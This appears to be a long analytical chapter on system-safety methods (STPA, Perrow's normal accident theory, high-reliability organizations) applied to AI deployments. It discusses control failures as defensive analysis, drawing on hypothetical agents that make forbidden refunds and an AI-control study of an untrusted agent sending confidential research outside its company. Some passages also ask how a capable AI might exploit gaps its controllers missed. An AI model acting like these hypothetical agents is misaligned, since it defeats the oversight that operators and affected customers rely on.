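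| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The manager does not pause refunds while the agent is paying forbidden ones |
| Provided | The manager pauses refunds on a day when a billing error has charged thousands of customers twice |
| Wrong time | The manager pauses refunds only after the monthly accounts arrive, weeks after the forbidden payments began |
| Wrong duration | The manager restores refunds before anyone has corrected the agent |

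The entry for "provided" is the easiest to overlook, because a team that thinks of the pause only as a safeguard may never consider that pausing could harm people.

**Loss scenarios.** The analyst now asks how each unsafe action could come about. If the manager does not pause the refunds, the most likely reason is that the ratings look excellent. Every improper refund pleases a customer, so the ratings, which are the manager's only source of information, improve as the agent behaves worse. The manager may also assume that the finance department checks refunds, while finance assumes that the manager does, as in the Milstar case. Or the manager may press the button, but the payment software still processes the refunds already in its queue.

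Each scenario leads to a requirement. Somebody has to compare a sample of refunds with the policy without looking at the ratings. One named person has to be responsible for this check. The pause has to stop the queue as well and confirm that the queue has stopped.

A bow tie could have included these measures too, but the analyst would get to them differently. Everything in this story could meet its requirements, including the ratings software, which reports the ratings accurately. An analyst looking for something broken might therefore find nothing, while asking what the manager would have to believe leads straight to the ratings.

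STPA also has drawbacks. Even this toy structure has about six control actions, so the analyst has to consider some two dozen entries before writing any scenarios. STPA doesn't need probabilities, which is an advantage when nobody has good ones, but the company also can't use it to decide which scenario to fix first.

### What analysts have found in AI systems

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, made an early case for bringing this approach to AI. The chapter organizes its argument around seven lessons from Leveson's book and draws its evidence from past cases. One is a 2016 crash in Florida, in which the driver of a Tesla using the "Autopilot" feature died when the car did not brake for a truck crossing its path. US investigators found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe infers that the carmaker should have either ensured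 that the vision system could detect predictable hazards such as a crossing truck, or limited the feature to situations in which its mistakes could not be dangerous. The second option constrains where the system operates, and it would work even without a better vision system.

His other main case is a Dutch scandal in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a system that scored people for risk. Dobbe checks the case against Leveson's four conditions for control. A controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. The system acted on improper inputs, had no model of what a false accusation does to a family, and had no constraint ruling out unjustified accusations. Testing the accuracy of the scores would not have revealed most of these problems.

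Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three systems: a regression model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that adjusts insulin doses for diabetics, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They chose systems that differ in how much a person stays involved. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

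They found that the steps and key concepts carry over to AI, but that analysts have to adapt them to systems that are opaque, act on their own or produce complex outputs. These problems differ greatly between the three cases, since a doctor can read a regression formula but nobody can read an image generator that way. They turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE. They also concluded that STPA helps analysts see harms that build up from several small issues and trace each harm to somebody who could reduce it. These are the impressions of people who used the method themselves, so they are reasonable evidence that it is workable but weaker evidence that it is better than the alternatives.

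Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, moved to the kind of company that builds the most capable models. He observed that these companies identify hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, and do not describe a systematic method. His test case came from an existing sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside such a company and that the company does not fully trust. The sketch belongs to a field called AI control, which designs safeguards to work even if a model is trying to cause harm. (Leveson uses "control" more broadly, for anything that enforces a constraint.)

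Mylius listed six losses, took 18 hazards from a threat model, and concentrated on one loss and one hazard, where the company loses confidential research because the agent sends it outside. Each control action he examined could be unsafe in several ways. He worked through four of these unsafe actions in detail, two of which involved people instead of the model. The responsible team might be slow to shut down the agent after an incident, or an auditor might judge a harmful piece of work trustworthy. He concluded that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss, and recommended it as a check on existing evaluations and emergency procedures.

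He also expects language models to do a growing share of the analysis, which would help with the long lists. But these models may share the agent's blind spots, as model judges do.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar setting, a coding agent inside an imaginary but typical AI company. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. It sets bow ties and fault trees aside partly because they assume an identifiable triggering event, whereas control could be lost gradually. Any top event for proxy gaming has the same problem.

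They reconstructed the company from public documents, assumed it already had a reasonable set of safeguards, and applied three methods, including STPA and STECA. STECA is a relative of STPA for early plans, in which the analyst reads a description of how an organization intends to work and looks for missing controllers and feedback. It turned up about 50 gaps. The public documents specified the technical safeguards fairly well but were much vaguer about who was in charge of them. The documents named nobody for four important tasks, including assessing catastrophic risk and pausing or restricting the AI system. They named someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could shrink it.

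Carlucci and colleagues identified eight hazards using STPA and focused on the case in which a company's safeguards do not match what its model can do. Across the methods, they found that delays in monitoring can make a correct intervention useless, like the late pause in the refund example. They used the remaining method, FRAM, to examine how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into a hazard. The results suggested that routine practice could slowly make safeguards less independent and less well calibrated.

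They caution that the company may have owners for those four tasks without saying so publicly, and that other analysts might have drawn a different structure and found different hazards. Still, a regulator could act on the ownership finding immediately by asking each developer who is responsible for each task.

### Can constraints hold an advanced AI?

One objection is that STAMP was made for systems that do not resist control, whereas a capable AI system might look for whatever its controllers forgot, like the burglar in the Swiss cheese discussion. Dobbe partly concedes this, writing in 2022 that building constraints into a learned system is "notoriously hard" and that no workable solution existed at scale. Training makes bad behavior less likely but does not rule it out.

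He replies that designers should put the constraints around the model, expect it to fail, and focus on whether the fail-safes work when it does. Passive controls, like access limits, are especially attractive here because they do not depend on the agent's judgment. Mylius's study also shows that STPA does not require a cooperative machine, because he treated the agent as possibly working against the company and could still carry out every step.

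But an analyst can only examine the control actions and connections in the diagram. A more capable agent can do more things, some of which may not be there. If a system reasons better than its analysts, a completed STPA would give little assurance that they had covered everything.

A better reply is that STAMP does not assume every system can be constrained. Leveson writes that the surest way to enforce some constraints is not to build or operate the system, and gives accidental nuclear explosions as an example. If analysts cannot name any person, rule or device that could hold an AI system within a constraint, the sensible response is not to deploy it. This only helps if somebody has the authority to make that decision. Pausing or restricting a system was one of the tasks for which Carlucci and colleagues could find no named owner.

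### Can operators understand what they control?

A second doubt concerns process models. If a controller needs an accurate model of what it controls, operators will struggle to control a learned system, because nobody wrote its rules or can fully explain its behavior. Leveson describes a precedent in high-pressure steam engines, whose boilers often exploded as the engines spread in the early nineteenth century. Engineers tried adding safety devices, but these did not solve the problem, because engineers did not fully understand what went on inside a boiler until well after the middle of the century.

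The usual reply is that a controller needs to know only what bears on the constraint. The head of an oil company has a different and much less detailed picture of each refinery than the refinery's manager, because the two make different decisions. Mylius similarly argues that many hazards arise in the system around a model, so analysts can find them without understanding its inner mechanisms. The support manager needs to know whether the policy allowed a refund, which she can check against the customer's records, but not why the agent paid it.

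This is a good reply for refunds, because someone can observe what matters. It is much weaker for the hazard Carlucci and colleagues focus on, because a company has to know a model's abilities to match safeguards to them. If its tests understate those abilities, the engineers, managers and regulator all rely on the same wrong information, and each may be reassured by the others' confidence.

Controllers' models of the systems they control also go out of date. The Ariane 5 rocket reused position-tracking software from the Ariane 4, which flew a different path. Nobody changed the software to fit the new path, and the rocket was lost shortly after launch. Similarly, when an AI company replaces one version of its AI model with another, its customers may be left with safeguards and habits that fit the old version.

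Part of the answer may lie in how engineers word the constraint. In Leveson's example of the door over a power source, the rule is that the power must be off whenever the door is *not closed*. "Whenever the door is open" would leave out the case in which the controller does not know the door's position. For AI, the equivalent would be to forbid a deployment unless evaluators have shown that the safeguards are adequate, instead of allowing it until somebody shows that they are not. That rule is burdensome because it makes ignorance a reason to stop, and a developer in a race will be tempted to reword it. It does not give anyone a better model of the system, but it prevents developers from treating the lack of one as evidence of safety.

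### Does STPA prevent harm?

None of these four AI studies shows that companies using STPA go on to have fewer or milder accidents with AI. Dobbe makes an argument, Rismani and colleagues report on their own use of the method, and Mylius analyzes hypothetical deployments, as do Carlucci and colleagues. The studies count or describe hazards. An effect on accidents would be hard to establish while serious accidents are rare and companies differ in so many other ways.

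Evidence from other fields is more encouraging but also limited. Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios that the others did and many more, at a lower cost. But they developed and teach the method, and finding more scenarios does not necessarily make a system safer. Their most persuasive comparisons involve accidents that had already happened but that the analysts did not know about. In some of these, only STPA found the cause. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in an existing service. Google's report estimated that fixing them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", but the people who made this estimate already knew about the incidents.

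Researchers could run the blind version of this test on AI now. They could take a deployment that has already gone wrong, have one team analyze it with STPA and another with the expert workshops developers currently use, tell neither what happened, and see which finds the cause.

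## Normal accident theory and where frontier AI sits on Perrow's chart

STPA depends on analysts finding dangerous interactions before an accident happens. Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, thought that in some systems nobody could find them all. He began developing normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where more than half of the reactor core melted. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, he traces the accident to four failures. Each would have been easy to handle separately, and three of them had happened before. The fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Together they produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

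Perrow used the terms *system accident* and *normal accident* for an accident in which two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that nobody anticipated, and the trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. "Normal" refers to the nature of the system, not to how often such accidents happen, and they may be very rare. In the extracts from his book collected in *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), he compares them to death, which is normal although each of us dies only once. Accidents in which a single part fails are far more common, and he thought people could prevent them.

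### Complex interactions and tight coupling

An interaction is *linear* if it belongs to the expected sequence of work, or if anyone can see it coming. A crane dropping its load on a boiler is a linear interaction, because the operator knows what will happen if the cable breaks. An interaction is *complex* if it is unplanned or unfamiliar, and the operators can't see it or can't quickly understand it.

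Perrow's example in *Normal Accidents* is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The hull tore where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, warmed up, leaked along a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. The crew sprayed water on the fire, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire crew opened a door, met a series of explosions and gave up on that part of the ship, believing that the oil was producing explosive gas. In fact, three used gas tanks stored just inside the door had burst in the heat. Nobody had designed the oil tank to affect the engine room or the gas tanks to affect the firefighting, but they did because they were close together.

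Perrow lists eight signs of complex interactions, each with a linear opposite:

| Complex | Linear |
|---|---|
| Parts sit close together | Parts are far apart |
| One part serves several others | Each connection has one purpose |
| Subsystems are interconnected | Subsystems are separate |
| Few substitutes | Easy substitutes |
| Many feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Controls affect each other | Each control does one thing |
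| Operators get indirect information | Operators get direct information |
| Limited understanding of the process | Extensive understanding |

*Coupling* describes how much time and slack people have once something goes wrong. A tightly coupled process cannot wait, has to follow a fixed order and can reach its goal in only one way. It has few spare supplies or people, and its backups are mostly the ones its designers planned. In a loosely coupled process, people can pause, change the order or improvise. Even a tightly coupled plant may leave some room for improvisation. At Three Mile Island, operators circulated coolant with two pumps that were not designed to cool a reactor core. One soon failed, and the other ran for days.

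### The four quadrants

Perrow drew the two variables as the axes of a chart and placed familiar systems on it. A selection:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

When part of a dam fails, everyone understands what is happening but may be unable to stop the water. A failure in the middle of an assembly line will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A university is full of unexpected interactions, many of them welcome, but it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault in the later stage can affect the earlier one, and operators may have little time to work out how.

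Perrow argues that system accidents are inevitable only in the top right quadrant, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity produces failures that defeat the safeguards and confuse the operators, and tight coupling lets those failures spread before the operators understand them. A system's position on the chart can also change. The jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced, and air traffic control became less tightly coupled once rules on separation and narrow routes kept aircraft apart.

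Systems in the top right quadrant also pose a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling calls for centralized control, because events move fast and only the top of the organization sees the whole system. Complexity calls for decentralized control, because only the people on the spot can make sense of an unusual combination of small failures. A dam can rely on centralized control and a university on decentralized control, but a nuclear plant needs both. Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, for an organization to be centralized and decentralized at once. Researchers who study high-reliability organizations dispute this.

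### What the textbook leaves out

Hendrycks explains the theory in about a page and defines complexity as "a large number of interactions between components." Perrow's idea is somewhat different. He writes that making drugs or fighter planes is far from simple but still linear, and that a complex system need not have many parts. He also thought that most interactions are linear even in complex systems. Hendrycks comes closer when he says that complexity can make a system infeasible to understand, but he treats this as a result of the large number of interactions. A developer who follows his definition might count the agents in a system and feel safe with only one, even though a single agent that can read email and send money may connect things that nobody meant to connect.

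He also leaves out the chart and the dilemma about control, and he softens Perrow's conclusion. He says that accidents are inevitable in complex and tightly coupled systems, so we should manage and mitigate the risks. Perrow thought that some systems could do so much harm that we should abandon them. Without that recommendation, the theory no longer addresses whether to have a dangerous system, only how to run it.

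The textbook's example of reducing complexity is color-coding electrical connections and shaping the plugs so that people cannot wire them wrongly. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) uses the same example to argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and overlooked measures that make a system simpler. The criticism is partly unfair, since Perrow did recommend redesigning systems to be more linear and less tightly coupled.

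### Earlier placements of AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, concluded that emerging AI systems meet "all of the relevant criteria" for normal accidents. He argued that many of them are opaque, so operators can only infer their internal state, and that they act too fast for people to stop an error in time. He suggested that many AI applications might be even more prone to such accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

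He allowed for exceptions, such as algorithms that advise courts on sentencing, where people act on the advice slowly enough to notice mistakes, "for now." He was most worried about military and cyber uses, where each side gains by being faster and interactions between rival systems could escalate into a "flash war."

His argument about opacity is weaker than it looks, because Perrow's complexity variable describes the interactions in a whole system, and an opaque part does not necessarily make a system complex. Nobody can fully explain the moves of a strong chess program, but if the program only displays moves on a screen, it has few ways to surprise anyone outside the game.

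Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, avoid this problem by scoring the AI together with whatever it controls. They rate coupling and complexity on three levels each, then use a table to combine the ratings into a risk of a system accident, from low to catastrophic. A robot vacuum cleaner's movements get medium on both and a medium risk. The cleanliness of the floor gets a low risk because dirt builds up slowly and obviously. The fictional computer HAL 9000, which controls a spaceship's life support, gets high coupling and moderate complexity, and so a high risk.

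They had estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner used maliciously might do a few hundred dollars of damage. After they wrote that section, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of a person sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free them. They added a footnote admitting that this was worse than they had thought possible. The accident is a small example of an interaction that nobody had listed.

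Recent work mostly borrows Perrow's idea without the chart. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws on Perrow to divide risks into linear ones, which suit traditional risk management, and non-linear ones, for which it recommends methods such as STPA. *EAIR* (2026) lists normal accidents among the older ideas that anticipated its categories of failure in groups of AI agents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) calls failure a "normal" behavior of a system, but adds that designers who had foreseen it would probably have designed it out. Perrow argued that in some systems they can't foresee it. Most usefully, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires anyone who applies Perrow to a particular AI deployment to describe how its parts interact.

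### Six activities on the chart

"AI" is too broad to have one place on the chart, so the table uses Perrow's signs to place six activities separately. The placements are judgments rather than measurements.

| Activity | Interactions | Coupling | What is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Complex | Loose | Whether managers will use the slack |
| Pre-release testing | Between linear and complex | Loose | Whether the tests are sealed off from other systems |
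| Chat service | Between linear and complex | Loose | Whether users check the answers |
| Agent with tool access | Complex | Tight if it acts without approval | Coupling, which the designer chooses |
| Many agents working together | Complex | Usually tight | Whether laboratory results carry over |
| Released model weights | Complex | Loose | Whether coupling captures the danger |

**Training run.** In his book, Perrow distinguishes processes that assemble things from those that transform them, such as chemical production. In transformation processes, "we generally know what works, but sometimes do not know why." This describes training a large model well. Engineers also learn about the result indirectly, through test scores. But they can pause a run, return to a saved copy and try again, so the nearest neighbor on the chart is a research firm. This slack exists even if idle chips are expensive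 and managers in a race will not pause. A run that has gone wrong also does no harm outside the company as long as the model can't act outside it.

A single pre-release test is linear, since a tester asks a question and scores the answer. The results give only indirect information, because a model that answers well in a test may not behave well later. Coupling is loose, since testers can repeat or reorder the tests and a company can postpone a release. A test that gives the model a working internet connection belongs in the row for agents, even if the company calls it pre-release testing.

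Conversations in a chat service are mostly separate, which makes the service more linear. But they all depend on one model, so a bad update affects everyone at once, which makes the service more complex. Coupling is loose because a person normally reads the answer before anything happens, as in Maas's sentencing example. It is much tighter when a user pastes commands into a computer without reading them.

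**Agent with tool access.** Suppose an agent reads a shop's email and can also edit its prices. A supplier writes, as a joke, "Set everything to zero until Friday," and the agent does. Nobody had connected the inbox to the price list, but the agent links them, much as the shaft linked the tanker's pump room to its engine room. The coupling is tight if customers' orders go out within seconds, and loose if someone checks the new prices before they take effect the next morning. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expect more autonomous assistants to have greater potential for accidents caused by misinterpreted instructions.

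The evidence of complexity is strongest for systems of many agents working together. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reports experiments in which 24 to 200 language-model agents played repeated coordination games and developed shared conventions and biases that no single agent had. Coordination games are simpler than office work, so the size of this effect in real deployments is uncertain. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) concludes that "a system of safe agents is not necessarily a safe system of agents." It also notes that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially with the number of agents, but by Perrow's definition, complexity depends more on whether anyone expected the outcomes. Coupling is tight when agents act on each other's messages immediately, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that strongly coupled agents may amplify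 errors. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) hypothesizes that even perfectly aligned agents could fail together.

**Released model weights.** Thousands of people adapt and combine copies of the model in ways the developer never sees, which makes the interactions complex. But the copies run separately, so a failure in one does not immediately bring down the others. Perrow similarly concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought, after the year 2000 computer bug caused many failures that stayed isolated.

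Loose coupling is less reassuring for frontier AI than for a university, because Perrow's chart shows how fast trouble spreads but not whether anyone can undo it. Talking About Organizations explains that Perrow uses *incident* for a problem that a shutdown or some other remedy can reverse. The operator of a chat service can withdraw a bad update, but a developer cannot withdraw model weights that others have already copied.

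Only two of the six activities sit near the dangerous corner of the chart, and for both the coupling depends on how people deploy the model. A company that removes an approval step to save time moves its system toward tighter coupling without changing the model. The blanket claim that AI meets Perrow's criteria therefore seems wrong, but it becomes more accurate each time somebody removes a person from the process.

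### Who should be able to stop an agent?

Perrow's dilemma applies to the two rows near that corner. If a hospital uses a developer's agent to schedule operations, the head nurse may be the first to notice that the agent is behaving strangely. The developer can see whether the same thing is happening at other hospitals, and only the developer can repair the model. Waiting for the developer may take too long, but a nurse who tries to repair the schedule alone may make matters worse, as the operators did at Three Mile Island.

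One compromise is to let anyone on the spot pause the agent, but let only a central team restart it or widen its permissions. This works if pausing is safe, so the hospital needs a paper schedule to fall back on. The agent may itself be the part that has failed, so letting it judge when something is wrong would be a risky way to decentralize further.

### Do safeguards cause accidents?

Perrow claims that safety measures can cause accidents. Dulac and colleagues, who reject much of his theory, agree with him about redundancy. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. According to Princeton University Press's page for *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped to produce the Chernobyl meltdown. Simple additions can also have large effects. Collins,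 in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, retells a case in which a coffee maker on an airliner led to a fire and an emergency landing at night. The plane was overweight and had no landing flaps or reverse thrust. Its brakes caught fire and failed, and it ran off the end of the runway.

The same could happen with safeguards for AI. Maas warns that monitors and tripwires, which shut a system down when it does something suspicious, add parts that can fail quietly or react unexpectedly. They may also make operators trust the system too much. Hendrycks worries that several monitors might give people contradictory instructions. Williams and Yampolskiy discuss tools that explain an AI system's failures and note that two conflicting pressure gauges added to the confusion at Three Mile Island. They conclude that an AI is easier to fix if it reports only that something has gone wrong than if it gives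 a misleading reason.

None of this shows that safeguards do more harm than good. Suppose 1,000 agents have ten serious accidents a year, and a company adds a monitor that prevents nine of them but causes two new ones. Investigators will find that the monitor caused two of the three accidents that year. They might conclude that monitors are dangerous, even though this one cut accidents by 70%. Perrow's cases are accidents that happened, so they are evidence that safeguards can cause accidents, but not of how many they prevent.

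The argument is more useful for asking whether a safeguard adds a connection or removes one. Taking away an agent's access to the payment system removes a connection. A watchdog that can cancel the agent's refunds adds one, and if the agent mistakes a canceled refund for a technical error, it may issue the refund again. The two could keep reversing each other's actions while the customer receives a notice every few seconds. A watchdog that only alerts a person avoids this loop, but is slower. Dulac and colleagues similarly consider redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive engineering measures, and prefer to remove the hazard or simplify the design.

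### Abandon, restrict or redesign

Perrow proposes three remedies for systems that could cause a catastrophe: abandon them, scale them back sharply, or redesign them to be more linear and less tightly coupled. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he wanted to abandon existing nuclear plants because nobody could break them up into independent modules. That reason does not apply to AI in general because, as Maas notes, AI is arguably more flexible than a nuclear plant. Abandoning a refund agent would be excessive if a company can make it safe by delaying its payments.

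Perrow's reasoning does carry over to some uses of AI. Suppose a military wants an AI system to answer cyberattacks within milliseconds, without human approval. Adding a delay would defeat its purpose, and it would interact with an opponent's system that neither side had tested it with. If a mistake could start a war, his reasoning implies that the system should not be built. But governments will find these uses the hardest to give up, because a rival might keep them.

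The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* takes the opposite view, that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control without drastic policy interventions. It uses "normal" to mean ordinary, not in Perrow's sense. Perrow's chart mostly supports this view for a chat service. But when something goes wrong among fast agents that act on each other's messages, people lose control, so control would have to come from deliberate limits on the design.

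Restricting a system could mean capping how many actions an agent takes in an hour, requiring approval for large payments, or keeping it out of settings it wasn't designed for. These limits loosen the coupling but cost money. Perrow describes the same trade-off in nuclear power, where Canadian reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. An approval step also gives less protection than it seems if the person approving has no time or information to judge. Maas warns that such a person may serve mainly to take the blame.

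Redesign is the most promising remedy for AI. Perrow recommends modules that contain their own failures and that engineers can test separately. Safe agents do not necessarily add up to a safe system, but this is much less of a problem for Perrow's approach if the connections between the agents are narrow. An agent that sends free text can pass on any mistake or instruction, while one that can send only an order number and a capped amount can pass on very little. Narrow connections also remove some of the flexibility that companies buy agents for, and somebody has to test each agent again whenever its developer updates it.

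### Can anyone measure the two variables?

Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge that complexity is "ultimately subjective," because a process that confuses a beginner may look linear to an expert. They also find coupling hard to classify. Dulac and colleagues add that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity, so the two axes are not independent. Dams are a partial counterexample, because they are tightly coupled but still easy to understand.

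The line between a system accident and a part failure is unclear. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* suggests that the interface between two parts is itself a part. If so, an investigator could describe the tanker fire as the failure of a seal around a shaft. The Mars lander raised the same difficulty, since whether anything "failed" depended on how failure was defined.

For many decisions, a rough comparison is enough. Perrow treated both variables as matters of degree, and a company choosing between two designs for a refund agent needs to know only which is more tightly coupled. It could compare the time until an action becomes irreversible with the time that people need to respond:

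$$\text{slack} = t_{\text{irreversible}} - (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{act}})$$

If the bank can cancel a payment for 24 hours, a manager checks every 8 hours, and canceling takes 1 hour, the slack is at least 15 hours. If payments are final after a minute, the slack is almost 9 hours below zero, and the manager's checks cannot stop a payment. Complexity is harder to measure because it involves interactions people have not thought of. A company could list every way it expects one part of a system to affect another, then count how many of its later incidents followed a path not on the list.

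### Can the theory be wrong?

The theory is also hard to refute. Perrow defines a normal accident as one that happens although everyone tries very hard to be safe, but investigators can usually find somebody who did not. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years. Chernobyl followed in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but he counts neither as a normal accident, because bad management caused both. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) held that Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez had borne out his warnings "perfectly," but Perrow says that none of the four was truly a system accident. It is unclear what would count against the theory if accidents that happen can be put down to mistakes and the absence of others to their rarity.

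Researchers can test normal accident theory by comparing plants. Given similar care, complex and tightly coupled plants should have more system accidents than others. Perrow reports that in 1999 Wolf and Berniker found a way to measure complexity and coupling in chemical plants, and that their results supported his theory. Perrow is not a neutral judge of his own theory, and chemical plants are very different from software, but researchers could run a similar test on AI agents.

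Calling accidents "inevitable" can also obscure who is responsible for them. A writer for AIhub objects that blaming a disaster on an AI's "autonomous behavior" hides the people who set its permissions, trained it and approved its use. Calling the disaster a "normal accident" could hide them too, although Perrow himself blamed the elites who chose to build such systems.

We also need to know how long to expect to wait for an "inevitable" accident. Williams and Yampolskiy cite Shrivastava and colleagues, who consider inevitability irrelevant in practice if the accident is likely to come long after the system has closed. But its relevance also depends on the number of systems, because small chances add up across them, as they do over repeated attacks on a safeguard. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year will probably run for 30 years without one, but at least one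 of a hundred such systems will probably have an accident in that time. An AI developer that installs the same agent at hundreds of companies should therefore expect an accident, even if each customer can reasonably expect to avoid one.

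## High-reliability organizations as a model for AI developers

In 1984, the year Perrow's book appeared, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that did hazardous work and had few accidents. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* names three of them: the psychologist Karlene Roberts, the physicist Gene Rochlin, and Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown for the US Marines. They looked at air traffic control, electricity networks, nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers. Their work led to the theory of high-reliability organizations (HROs). Its supporters think that good management can keep even complex, tightly coupled systems free of serious accidents for long periods.

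### Life on a flight deck

Aircraft carriers were the most extreme case. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) quotes an officer who compares a carrier to San Francisco's airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side, planes taking off and landing at the same time, and live bombs lying around. The officer adds that the crew are 20-year-olds, half of whom have never seen an airplane up close.

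Almost the whole crew of an aircraft carrier changes about every forty months. Rochlin and colleagues concluded that this turnover did some harm but also helped, because it made constant training necessary. Everyone except the most junior was teaching one job while learning another, and newcomers questioned habits that a settled crew might have stopped noticing. Much of the crew's knowledge was not in any manual, and long-serving petty officers carried it from ship to ship. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw that the risks were higher.

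They were also surprised by who could give orders. A carrier is formally a steep hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck has the authority, and the duty, to halt flight operations on seeing a danger. Sailors are not punished for mistaken halts and often receive public praise for correct ones. This arrangement is the theory's answer to Perrow's dilemma about who should be in charge. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that these organizations decentralize decisions but keep policy and culture highly centralized, so a sailor who halts operations alone is following a rule that the whole ship shares.

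The Navy's record is impressive but hard to interpret. It lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, but fewer flights would also lower these counts, and the Navy was improving its ships and landing equipment too. Dulac and colleagues say that carrier landings still have a relatively high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities. They also object to Roberts's test for high reliability, which an organization passes if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. They argue that almost any hazardous business would pass, because one can imagine a failure at every second of the day.

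Even a fairer version of the test would be of little use for AI developers, because they have carried out too few comparable operations. If an organization completes 10,000 dangerous operations without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3 in 10,000 per operation. After ten frontier model releases without a catastrophe, we could only be 95% confident that the risk is below about 26% per release, even assuming that every release is equally risky.

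The researchers also studied parts of organizations rather than whole ones. Flight operations are only one job on an aircraft carrier, where the crew also has to navigate, handle weapons and feed six thousand people. *Organizing for Reliability* cautions that such units do not necessarily represent the whole organization. Similarly, a careful safety team inside an AI company is weak evidence that the company as a whole is careful.

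### Five principles

Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned this research into advice for managers in *Managing the Unexpected* (2007). The table gives their five principles with a practice for each, and the part that Hendrycks thinks AI could play:

| Principle | A practice | Possible part for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Study near misses for what they can teach | Detect anomalies, though he thinks AI is poor at recognizing near misses |
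| Reluctance to simplify | Be suspicious when an event looks familiar | Suggest explanations for a failure and attack weak ones |
| Sensitivity to operations | Make it safe for front-line staff to speak up | Combine information from many sources in real time |
| Commitment to resilience | Rehearse the worst cases | Invent surprising situations for drills |
| Deference to expertise | Let whoever knows most decide, whatever their rank | Judge whether a person or an AI is better placed to handle a problem |

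Weick and Sutcliffe illustrate the principles of high-reliability organizations with a planned burn that went out of control. In May 2000, a crew in New Mexico set out to burn 300 acres to remove fuel that might feed a larger fire. The man in charge rated the job as low to moderate in difficulty, using a scale posted online by mistake. On the correct scale, it would have been moderate to high, and he was not qualified to lead a high-complexity burn. At three in the morning, after sending most of the tired crew home, he asked for twenty fresh firefighters. The dispatcher decided to wait for a supervisor who came in at seven. When they spoke again, the dispatch office would not release a crew unless he declared that the fire had escaped, and he replied that he was trying to prevent that. The fire destroyed 235 homes and did about $1 billion of damage.

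An expert's presence can also make others careless. Paul Gleason, a famous firefighter, took charge that morning, and Weick and Sutcliffe raise the remote possibility that others watched less closely because they assumed he would notice anything wrong. An AI system that monitors operations could have the same effect on staff, especially if it is usually right.

The advice is hard to follow, and *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* argues that research on these organizations oversimplifies the obstacles. One obstacle is limited access to information, because people cannot worry about failures they never hear about.

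### The dispute over near misses

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired incorrectly and signaled nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer in a car stopped them on the runway.

The political scientist Scott Sagan collected cases like this from the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and concluded that the evidence favored Perrow. In this case, a bear, a nervous guard and a wiring mistake combined in a way nobody had planned for, though a supporter of high-reliability theory could reply that somebody checked in time. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) says that Sagan's cases could show either how lucky we have been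 or how well defended the system is, and notes that no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. Hendrycks also leaves the question open.

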